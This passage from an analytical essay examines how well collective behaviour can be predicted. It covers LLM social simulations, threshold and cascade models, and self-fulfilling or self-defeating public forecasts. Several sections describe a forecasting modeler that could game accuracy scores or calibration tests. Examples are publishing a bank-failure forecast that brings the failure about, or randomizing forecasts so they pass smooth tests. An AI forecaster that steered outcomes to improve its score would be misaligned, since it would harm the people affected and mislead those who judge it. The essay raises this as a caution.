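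Some evidence suggests that the passage of time matters. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared language models of different sizes on opinion surveys, choices from Centaur's training data, and predictions of people's answers in 2019 from their interviews since 1986. More computation helped with all three, but accuracy improved more slowly for the 2019 answers than for most of the opinions and choices. Larger models were also no better at reproducing some human tendencies, such as risk aversion. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so any claim about bigger ones is an extrapolation.

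To simulate people who influence one another, a modeler has to know how each of them responds to the others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can rarely measure this directly in humans outside small experiments, and that people may behave differently in a laboratory. Simulating each person realistically wouldn't be enough, either. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that collective outcomes often depend on who sees what, who acts when and what the institutions allow. A cabinet's decision, for example, might depend on whether the defence minister speaks first and which of her colleagues have read the intelligence report. Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) points out that one agent's output becomes a message or memory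 to which other agents respond, so a small change in a prompt may affect the whole group.

Researchers have compared a few simulated societies with real ones. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 one-month periods on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. The simulation produced plausible daily activity, short discussions and a realistic imbalance between a few heavy users and many occasional ones. But its users were more toxic than the real ones, and pairs of users were less likely to interact again. The simulation reproduced the community's general character, which is much easier than predicting what the community would do on a given occasion.

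The closest comparison with a joint outcome uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (not cooperating) while others cooperate. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 units by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected. After each round, players learned what their neighbours had done and chose again.

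The best of nine models reproduced the overall pattern of the human game, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. It also reproduced the surprising finding that people cooperated about as much when some players had many more neighbours than others. Its agents cooperated somewhat less than humans did, 29% of the time instead of 37% in the four-neighbour version. They also varied much less than humans, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 17, and responded differently to their neighbours' behaviour. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the round-to-round changes in cooperation more realistic in the four-neighbour version, but the other agents' decision rules were still wrong.

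A simulation that gets the total right using the wrong rules may fail when the incentives change, which is when a modeler would most need it. The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked the best by comparing all nine with the human results. Someone simulating the next ten years of a treaty would have to choose a model before there were any results to compare it with.

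## Groups: when individual errors cancel and when they spread

Independent choices average out in an election, much as individual births do across a country. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum and each independently has a 51% chance of choosing option A. The modeler's best guess about any one voter will be wrong 49% of the time, but A is practically certain to win.

When *n* voters independently choose A with probability *p*, the standard deviation of A's share is

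√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With ten million voters, the standard deviation of A's vote share is 0.016 percentage points. A loses only if its share falls one percentage point below the expected 51%, a drop of more than 60 standard deviations. Averaging is less reliable in smaller groups, so A would win about 98% of the time with 10,000 voters but only 58% with 101.

Real voters don't decide independently, because they live through the same recessions and hear about the same scandals. Suppose that such events raise or lower every voter's chance of choosing A by the same amount, and that this shared swing has a standard deviation τ of 3 points. The variance of A's share is then approximately

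*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ².

A larger electorate shrinks the first term but not the second. A now loses whenever the swing against it exceeds one point, so its chance of winning falls to about 63%. For prediction, the ten million voters are equivalent to about 280 independent ones.

A modeler could easily miss the shared swing, because the correlation between any two voters' choices in this example is only 0.004. If the modeler simulated all ten million voters independently, giving each one the right probability, A would win in every run, and the modeler would be far too confident in that result.

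A swing of 3 points is realistic, because the polling averages in Verasight's Senate test typically missed each candidate's share by about that much and tended to err in the same direction. A better modeler might predict part of the swing, for example from economic data. But to be 95% sure that an option expected to get 51% will win, the modeler would have to cut the typical error from 3 points to about 0.6, which means accounting for 96% of the variation in swings.

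### A crowd in a square

A shared swing comes from an outside influence on all the voters. When people also respond to one another, misjudging one person can mean misjudging everyone. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might start a riot.

In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before she joins in. At that number, the benefits of rioting begin to exceed the costs, such as the risk of arrest, which falls as the riot grows. In a crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

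If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey that measured everyone's threshold to within one person would not be precise enough to distinguish the two crowds. Granovetter adds that newspapers would probably blame a radical crowd for the first event and a lone troublemaker for the second.

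The general rule is short. If *r* is the share of the crowd now rioting and *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, then the share rioting at the next step is *F*(*r*). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Whether a small disturbance matters depends on the slope of *F* at that point, which is the number of people each new rioter brings in directly. Call this number *b*. If *b* is less than 1, one extra rioter eventually adds

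1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

people, including herself. That is two people if *b* is 0.5 and ten if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more the sum has no limit, and the riot keeps growing until it reaches people whose thresholds are further apart. In Granovetter's first crowd *b* is exactly 1 throughout, so the riot can spread to everyone, but a single gap is enough to stop it.

Because evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbed slowly to about six. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100.

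Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose a woman will join once half the crowd is rioting, and 48 of the 100 people are. If she counts each friend twice, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter's colleagues added random friendships to the crowd in which everyone had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter. Adding them to the crowd with the gap rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. A modeler would therefore need to know who influences whom as well as each person's threshold.

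Who turns up can also decide the outcome. Suppose thresholds are evenly spread across a city and crowds of 100 gather at random. In about half of these crowds, either nobody is willing to start or nobody is willing to be second, so at most one person riots. Two cities with identical attitudes could therefore have very different histories of rioting. Once a crowd has gathered, though, the model contains no chance, as with sensitive dependence in a chaotic system, so a modeler that knew every threshold and friendship exactly could predict the result.

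### When individual randomness helps

People in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds perfectly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, asked what happens if they sometimes act out of character. At each step, a person with threshold *T* takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *L* is the percentage already taking part and *m* controls how strictly people obey their thresholds. People can also drop out again. With *m* at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 10 has a 12% chance of acting at a given step even if nobody else has. Averaged over all situations, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time.

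Near Granovetter's critical point, this randomness made the crowd easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds of 100 people from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their thresholds strictly, a quarter of the crowds mobilised almost completely and the rest failed. With the added randomness, every crowd reached almost full participation within 25 steps, because somebody always acted early and filled the gap in thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 reached that level in about 10 steps. Crowds of 10 had fewer people who might fill a gap, and their outcomes remained nearly as unpredictable as before.

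This is averaging in another form. Nobody can say who will fill the gap, but in a large enough crowd somebody almost certainly will.

The same randomness made other crowds less predictable. When too few people had low thresholds and everyone strictly followed their threshold, nothing happened, which is easy to forecast. Once people could deviate from their thresholds, a few random acts sometimes set off the whole crowd. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that unexpected uprisings may come mostly from individuals acting out of character, and unexpected failures mostly from who happened to be present. They tested this only in simulations. Applying it to a real crowd would require knowing how its thresholds are distributed, and people have good reasons to hide their thresholds from a government that might arrest them.

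### Hidden preferences and the revolutions of 1989

In November 1989, Jan Urban, an activist in the Czechoslovak opposition group Charter 77, suggested that the group contest the elections due in June 1991. His friends laughed at him for being unrealistic. A week later thousands of students filled Wenceslas Square in Prague, a general strike followed, and the Communist government fell. The opposition had closely followed the upheavals in Poland, Hungary and East Germany, but had not realised that its own country was ready for one.

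The economist Timur Kuran had already published a theory of such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He distinguishes the political views people hold privately from the ones they express in public, and calls the gap between them preference falsification. In his model, a person deciding which side to support openly weighs how others will treat her and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. The first consideration favours whichever side looks stronger. The discomfort is greatest for those whose private views differ most from their public ones. As the opposition appears to grow, the people who dislike the government most switch first. That makes the opposition look stronger still, and others follow.

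Kuran's thresholds work much like Granovetter's, but they are harder to observe because people conceal the views that determine them. For example, two countries could each have a population that publicly supports the government unanimously. In the first, the opposition would grow on its own only if people believed that more than 50% of the population supported it, and it would then settle at 80%. In the second, a belief that just over 20% supported it would be enough, and it would then grow to 100%. Kuran measures a country's "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the level of perceived support needed to start this growth from the level the opposition would eventually reach. This gives 0.3 for the first country and 0.8 for the second, although an observer who saw only public behaviour could not tell them apart.

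In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe. He argued that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled both one another and outside experts about whether an uprising could succeed. Each person saw apparent supporters everywhere and concluded that resistance was hopeless.

The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 shows how little inside information can help. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he went into exile. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would accept him when his French visa expired the following April. A modeler with access to the opposition leaders' private conversations would have learned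 that they expected to fail.

The modeler would have done better to read the private messages of ordinary Iranians, which might have revealed how many were only pretending to support the Shah. But in Kuran's model, private discontent can't start a revolution by itself. Something also has to make the opposition look stronger or change the rewards for supporting it, and that may be a small event that nobody could foresee. Suppose the modeler works out that any of various incidents would bring the government down, and that the chance of at least one happening in a given month is 2%. It can then put the chance of a revolution at about 70% within five years, but only 2% next month.

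Kuran's theory predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world (*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, 1995). This is persuasive for observers who can see only public behaviour. For a modeler that could measure private opinion continuously, it is still persuasive that the date of a revolution would be a surprise, but less so that the danger of one would be.

The theory is also easier to apply after a government falls than before, because any government that falls suddenly can look as if it had hidden opponents all along. The theory must also explain why most unpopular governments don't fall. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) treats the rarity of these cascades as something to be explained, and uses computer simulations to look for the conditions that make them more or less likely.

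### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun 1989 to see how often the Czechoslovak government would have survived, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to rerun collective choices on a much smaller scale. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes their Music Lab, a website where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

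The researchers randomly assigned visitors to different versions of the site. In one version, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads. All the versions had the same songs and, on average, the same kind of visitors, so any large differences in what became popular had to come from chance and from people influencing one another.

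Different songs became hits in different worlds. The independent visitors' downloads measured how appealing each song was without the influence of other people's choices. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but results for those in between varied enormously. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed songs in order of popularity, which made earlier choices more noticeable, the worlds differed even more.

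This is direct evidence of a limit on prediction. A modeler that knew everything about the songs and the visitors' average tastes could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit, because that information was the same for all eight worlds. It would have needed to know who would arrive first in each world and what they would choose. Prediction would have become much easier after a few hundred downloads.

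The songs in the experiment were free and by unknown bands, so visitors had little reason not to follow the crowd. People may resist influence more when they already have firm opinions or more to lose. Yet Macy and Evtushenko cite a 2019 experiment on politics, which Macy worked on, where the side each party's supporters took on an issue could also depend on what the first few people had chosen.

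### Which posts will spread

Martin and colleagues ran a test with far more data. They collected 852 million Twitter posts containing web links from February 2015 and tried to predict how many times other users would share each post. They used only information available before the sharing began, such as the subject of the link, the poster's follower count and how widely the poster's earlier posts had spread.

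The best model had an R² of 0.42 on all the posts, and 0.48 on the 183 million for which every fact was available. Facts about the content predicted very little, with an R² below 0.05 even when they included how well the same link had done before. The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the facts together.

Martin and colleagues argue that most of the remaining variation probably reflects chance, since adding more facts had stopped improving the predictions. That alone is weak evidence, because a new kind of fact might still help, as intentions did in predicting births. So to find the limit on prediction, they simulated 8 billion cascades, the chains of sharing that follow a post, on an artificial network of 7 million accounts. In the simulation, a post's quality was the average number of further people each sharer brought in, which is the same quantity as *b* in the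 riot.

They then calculated how well a modeler could predict a cascade's size from the post's quality and the account that started it. With *b* at a realistic 0.2 to 0.3 and all posts of equal quality, the best possible R² was about 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when quality averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% from post to post, even though the modeler still knew each post's quality exactly.

The likely reason is that the most contagious posts produce the largest and least predictable cascades. A simplified version of the process shows why. If each sharer brings in a random number of others with an average of *b* (a Poisson distribution, in statistical terms), and nobody sees the post twice, the cascade has an average size of 1/(1 − *b*) and a standard deviation of

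√(*b*/(1 − *b*)³).

When *b* is 0.5, the average size is 2 and the standard deviation is also 2. When *b* is 0.9, the average is 10 but the standard deviation is 30. Small mistakes about quality also matter more when *b* is high, because raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average size to 20.

Martin and colleagues also gave the modeler imperfect estimates of quality. For posts with a *b* of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimates rose from 20% to 30%. All the posts in this test had the same true quality, so a modeler with that information could have ignored the estimates without losing accuracy. The result seems to apply to a modeler that lacks this information, as is usual outside a simulation.

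These ceilings hold no matter how many past posts the modeler has studied, but they treat each follower's decision to share as random. A modeler that also knew which followers were awake, bored or already angry about the subject might do better than 0.60. Martin and colleagues expect the practical limits to be even lower in other complex social systems, where data are harder to get. That seems reasonable for hit songs and fashions, but less so for decisions such as ratifying a treaty, where the people involved often say in advance what they will do.

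A recent review by Xu and colleagues concludes more generally that interactions between the parts of a system can amplify or damp a trigger, so researchers may be able to work out the overall pattern of responses but not the exact size of the response to a particular trigger. For example, a modeler might predict fairly well how many posts will reach a million people next month, but not which ones.

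### Telling averaging from tipping

A modeler can sort collective decisions by *b*, the number of people who would directly follow each person who changed their choice for no particular reason. If *b* is well below one, such changes die out and mistakes about individuals largely cancel. If it is close to one or above, a small mistake can change the whole outcome. The modeler has to estimate *b* both for the present situation and for any situation that a plausible shock could bring about. In the second of Kuran's imaginary countries, a lone protester would attract nobody, but a demonstration that suggested 25% support for the opposition would bring down the government.

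When a modeler predicts a census total, errors about individuals mostly cancel. A family that moves abroad may persuade a few relatives to follow, but not the rest of the population. The remaining difficulty is predicting shared influences, such as a war that brings in refugees or a fault in the way officials count people.

A **close referendum** is usually an averaging case too, but its result depends on which side of 50% the total falls. Voters influence one another, which enlarges any shared swing. If each person who changes her mind brings 0.2 others with her on average, a swing of 3 points becomes 3.75, and the chance that an option expected to get 51% will win falls from 63% to just over 60%. If each brings 0.8 others, the swing becomes 15 points and the chance falls to about 53%.

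In a **bank run**, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so those who come late may get nothing. *b* may be almost zero on an ordinary day and far above one after a rumour. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling said that a model like Granovetter's applies to bank runs and political revolutions, among other cases, and can have several stable outcomes. A modeler that knew a bank's accounts perfectly might still not know which outcome its depositors would produce. Deposit insurance makes prediction easier by removing most of the reason to copy other depositors.

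In a legislature's **treaty vote**, errors in predicting individual members can either cancel or spread. The United States Senate has 100 members and needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, which is 67 votes if everyone is present. Suppose each senator independently has a 70% chance of voting yes. The treaty then passes about 78% of the time. In a public vote with ten million independent voters, the same probabilities would make a two-thirds majority practically certain. Now suppose that 60 senators will certainly vote yes, 20 will certainly vote no, and the remaining 20 consist of one undecided senator, equally likely to vote yes or no, and 19 who will vote the same way as that senator. The expected number of yes votes is still 70, but the chance of approval is only 50%. To predict the result, the modeler then needs to predict only the undecided senator's vote.

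## Predictions that change what people do

The crowds, voters and depositors considered so far never learned what the modeler expected of them. Once people hear a prediction, or can guess it from what the modeler does, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. If a modeler with an excellent record announced on Monday that a bank had a 60% chance of failing by Friday, many depositors would withdraw their money at once, and the bank might fail even if it had been sound before the announcement.

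### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a false rumour that it can't pay its depositors starts a run, and within two days it can't pay them. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but makes people act in ways that make it true. He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet's orbit.

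Merton thought that a belief in war could work the same way. If two governments are convinced that war is inevitable, each treats the other's defensive preparations as a threat and arms further, which helps bring about the war. He also mentioned the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself. For example, a warning of heavy traffic on a bridge may lead so many drivers to take other routes that the bridge stays clear.

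A reflexive prediction fulfills or defeats itself by changing the outcome it is about. Philosophers used to call a prediction reflexive only if publishing it was enough to settle whether it came true. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) argues that this is too narrow because chance plays some part in nearly all social events, so he also counts predictions whose publication only changes the probability of the event.

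In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to choose. If nobody publishes a forecast, Smith has a better than 99.9% chance of winning. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who hadn't planned to vote turn out for Jones, who then has a better than 99.9% chance.

Reflexive predictions also make it harder to judge a forecaster by her record. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst thinks A's coin will favour X, and so predicts that X will win. If she keeps her prediction to herself, X has a 75% chance of winning if she is right about A and a 25% chance if she is wrong, so a victory for X is fairly good evidence for her theory. If she announces it and persuades B to vote for X, those chances rise to 100% and 50%,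 so the same victory is weaker evidence. If her announcement alone decided the election, the victory would be no evidence for her theory.

A famous modeler could build up a long list of successes from self-fulfilling predictions without understanding much. The people involved might not notice that the prediction caused the outcome. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misunderstanding part of his definition. For example, depositors who ruin a bank by rushing to withdraw their money conclude that it must have been unsound all along.

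### A forecast that allows for its own effect

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate about public forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Suppose a forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive next year. Farmers plant more of it, and the price falls. If she anticipates this and announces a low price, they plant less and the price rises, so it can seem that whatever she announces will be wrong.

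Two papers published in 1954 showed that she can often escape this problem. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about social events more generally, using a market as their example. Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and *g*(*p*) the share she receives after voters have reacted to it. The forecaster needs a value of *p* for which

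*g*(*p*) = *p*.

Such a value is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

At least one fixed point must exist if *g* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Since the result must lie between 0% and 100%, the result minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0% and at most zero when the forecast is 100%. Without jumps, the difference must equal zero at some forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this conclusion to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

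In an election where voters like to back a winner, a candidate's vote share might be 0.4 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is the share a forecaster announces. If she announces 50%, the candidate gets 55%. If she announces 55%, the candidate gets 56.5%. She can find the correct forecast by solving *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which gives 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1%.

In another election, voters sympathise with the underdog, and the share is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 50% again produces a result of 55%, but a forecast of 55% produces 52.5%. A forecast of 0.8/1.5, or 53.3%, produces a result of 53.3%. In both elections, a forecast can affect how people vote and still be exactly right.

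A forecaster who publishes her predictions has to know how people will respond to them. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too optimistic when they concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events are the ones she would face even if she kept her predictions private.

### What the argument takes for granted

Suppose the forecaster in the first election slightly underestimates how much voters like a winner, and the true share is 0.4 + 0.4*p*. She announces 57.1%, and the candidate gets 62.9%. A forecast of 66.7% would have been correct. She misses by almost six points even though her only error was about how strongly voters react to her forecast.

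That reaction depends partly on how many people believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each level of trust has its own fixed point, so a correct forecast may exist that the forecaster never finds. Trust may also change quickly. A modeler that had just predicted three elections correctly would have more influence on the fourth, and could no longer rely on what it had learned from the first three.

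Trial and error sometimes works. If the forecaster always announces the previous result, her error shrinks at each election to 30% of its size in the first example and to half its size in the second. But if the share is 1.3 − 1.5*p*, this method fails. The correct forecast is 52%, but if she starts at 50%, she gets results of 55%, then 47.5%, then 58.75%, and each error is 1.5 times the previous one. She could still find the answer by correcting only part of her error each time, if there were many elections and voters always reacted in the same way.

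The direction in which people react also matters. Palacio-Vera models a society of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. People in his model revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough people are hermits, a forecaster who could predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how far people trust her. If everyone is a tracker and trusts her completely, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible, because her announcement determines what they do.

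A forecaster with that much influence may have several correct forecasts to choose from. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if the published forecast is 20% or less, and a 99% chance if the forecast is 50% or more, with the chance rising in a straight line in between. Forecasts of 10%, about 25% and 99% would all be correct, though moving the middle one up or down by one point would make it wrong by about two. By choosing which of these to publish, the forecaster largely decides whether the bank fails.

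Scoring the modeler on accuracy would give it a bad incentive. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Lower scores are better, so a modeler optimizing only for its score would announce that the bank was about to fail.

Some critics reject the assumption of continuity. John Barrow of the University of Sussex objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who tells one person whether she will say yes or no, but it matters much less for a large electorate. If changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be correct to within one vote.

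Forecasting probabilities can also restore continuity. *Fixed points and free will*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers people who act at random, with probabilities that depend on the forecast they hear. If those probabilities vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct even after people hear it.

Even economies that look well behaved may not meet the conditions of the 1954 argument. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

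### When every forecast is wrong

A sharp threshold in people's reactions can make it impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose a government wants to leave a treaty, but won't do so if its neighbours have sanctions ready. The neighbours prepare sanctions whenever the published chance of withdrawal is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% then makes withdrawal certain, and any forecast of 50% or more prevents it, so no published forecast can match the actual chance of withdrawal.

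Once the modeler has chosen a forecast, it knows exactly what the government will do, but it can't publish that knowledge without making it false. Its best possible Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by announcing exactly 50%, and a forecaster who knew nothing could get the same score the same way.

Thresholds like this are common because people often use forecasts to decide whether to act. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off. If that attention works, the results jump at the cut-off.

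The modeler can do better on some tests by choosing its forecast at random. Suppose it faces the treaty problem many times and tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. The government leaves every time the forecast is 49% and stays every time it is 51%. The average forecast is 50%, and the government leaves half the time, so the forecasts are right on average.

Whether the modeler looks well calibrated depends on how finely its forecasts are grouped. A chart that groups all forecasts between 45% and 55% would show perfect calibration, but a chart that splits that group at 50% would show that events forecast at 49% always happened and events forecast at 51% never did.

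Perdomo's work makes this precise. A calibration test gives each forecast *p* a weight *c*(*p*), multiplies it by the error *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and checks whether the average is close to zero. Equal weights test whether forecasts are right overall, and weights that rise with *p* test whether high forecasts are too high. If the modeler mixes forecasts of 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε equally in the treaty case, the average is

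½(0.5 + ε)[*c*(0.5 − ε) − *c*(0.5 + ε)].

If the weights are continuous, the two values of *c* become almost equal as ε shrinks, so the average approaches zero. No test of this kind can distinguish these forecasts from honest ones if ε is small enough. But a test that counts only forecasts below 0.5 has a weight that jumps from 1 to 0, so the average stays above 0.25 however small ε is.

The forecasts pass all the smooth tests but are useless as predictions. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, so they explain none of the variation in what governments do. A reader who noticed the pattern could predict every withdrawal by treating 49% as a yes and 51% as a no. But if the neighbours did the same, they would prepare sanctions at 49%, and the pattern would disappear.

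Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn to pass a broad range of tests however people react to its forecasts, even if it doesn't know their reactions in advance and a small change in the forecast can change them abruptly. In each round of one suitable method, the forecaster gives more weight to past errors from similar cases and forecasts, then chooses a new forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. In the treaty case, the event always happens after low forecasts and never after high ones, so the method moves the forecast towards 50%. After many rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. Perdomo's result covers forecasts that affect the outcome but not the facts the forecaster works from.

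This answers Morgenstern, but it requires a lot of repetition. For 100 smooth tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% probability that the average weighted error is no more than about 0.02 after a million rounds. After 10,000 rounds the limit is 0.21, which would allow very poor forecasts. Hospitals and lenders might have enough cases for the bound to be useful, but governments sign far fewer than a million treaties.

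Machine-learning researchers call this field performative prediction. They call a forecaster stable if no rival could beat it on the outcomes that its own forecasts produced. An optimal forecaster does at least as well as any rival would have done by publishing different forecasts and so producing different outcomes. A stable forecaster can be far less accurate than an optimal one. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is always one percentage point above a forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who mixes forecasts close to 50% passes every smooth test, with a Brier score of about 0.25. One who announced 0% would get a better score, 0.01, because the announcement would make the event very rare. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor here has to steer events as well as forecast them. This is a reason to be wary of rewarding a powerful modeler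 for accuracy alone.

### How much forecasts move people

These problems matter only if people respond strongly to forecasts, and there is little good evidence on whether they do. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. They then told participants that polls showed public support at a figure chosen at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% increased participants' own support by about 8 points on average.

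That is equivalent to a slope of about 0.14 in the election equation, less than half the 0.3 in the worked example. A forecast that exaggerated a candidate's support by five points would add about 0.7 points to the result, enough to decide only a very close race. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, which didn't divide the parties, but only 6.3 and 3.5 points for the other two policies, and those smaller effects could be due to chance. People with strong opinions changed them least. The researchers measured opinions immediately after a single message, so the effect of months of polls on actual votes could be larger or smaller.

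Opposite reactions to a prediction may partly cancel out. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues explain in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that polls can move voters towards the leading party or towards parties that are behind, and that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. The overall result might therefore barely change, even though many people have changed their votes.

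Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, have made public forecasts much more visible. Votebeat, which covers election administration, cites an estimate of nearly $200 million in bets on the 2026 American midterms on two of these markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. Motta and Ralston (2026), in *Coming to an election near you*, note that CNN commentators regularly use Kalshi's odds. They suggest that good odds could bring a candidate better coverage, which could change voters' minds. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raises the concern that supporters of candidates who are behind may not bother to vote.

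Nobody has reliably measured either effect. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that odds influence donors, party leaders and journalists much more than ordinary voters, but calls the size of the effect an open question. After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, the market's probability that he would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Party leaders could see that figure, but they had also seen the debate, and nobody knows what they would have done without the market.

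Failed forecasts are just as hard to interpret. Nechepurenko notes that betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and that forecasts that October gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of becoming president. Remain and Clinton both lost. Overconfidence may have kept some of their supporters at home, or the forecasts may have been wrong. The losses could also have been chance, since a 75% favourite should lose a quarter of the time.

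In 2026, predictions most clearly affected how people behaved around an event, rather than the event itself. During the count in Los Angeles's mayoral primary in June, market odds favoured Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. Fortune (2026) reports that online influencers cited those odds when they accused officials of cheating to keep him out. Dean Logan, Los Angeles County's elections chief, said in a webinar that the difference between early returns and market expectations had made people suspicious of normal counting procedures. An election forecast can therefore affect whether people accept the result, even if it doesn't change any votes.

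Betting also gives people a financial interest in the outcome. Motta and Ralston mention gamblers who sent death threats to a journalist over a report on an Iranian missile attack. About half of American states have laws against betting on elections. According to Fortune, lawmakers wanted people to vote for the best candidate and not for a payout.

If betting odds change votes, a small number of people could have a lot of influence. AC Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 1% of Polymarket accounts accounted for 68% of the trading on congressional races, and ten accounts for 17%. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which simulates attempts to distort prices, leaves open whether prices affect voting and says the answer determines how worried policymakers should be.

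### Secret forecasts

A modeler could try to avoid these difficulties by keeping its forecasts secret. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argues that people's reaction to a public prediction differs fundamentally from their reaction to how someone treats them because of a private one. Secrecy does remove the logical problem in the treaty example. The modeler can privately tell its own government that the other country will stay in the treaty if sanctions are ready and leave if they aren't. Both statements remain correct whichever course the government chooses.

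But a forecast kept secret from the people it concerns can still change the outcome if someone else acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted soon after going home, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission, which makes the forecast self-defeating. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then fulfils the forecast.

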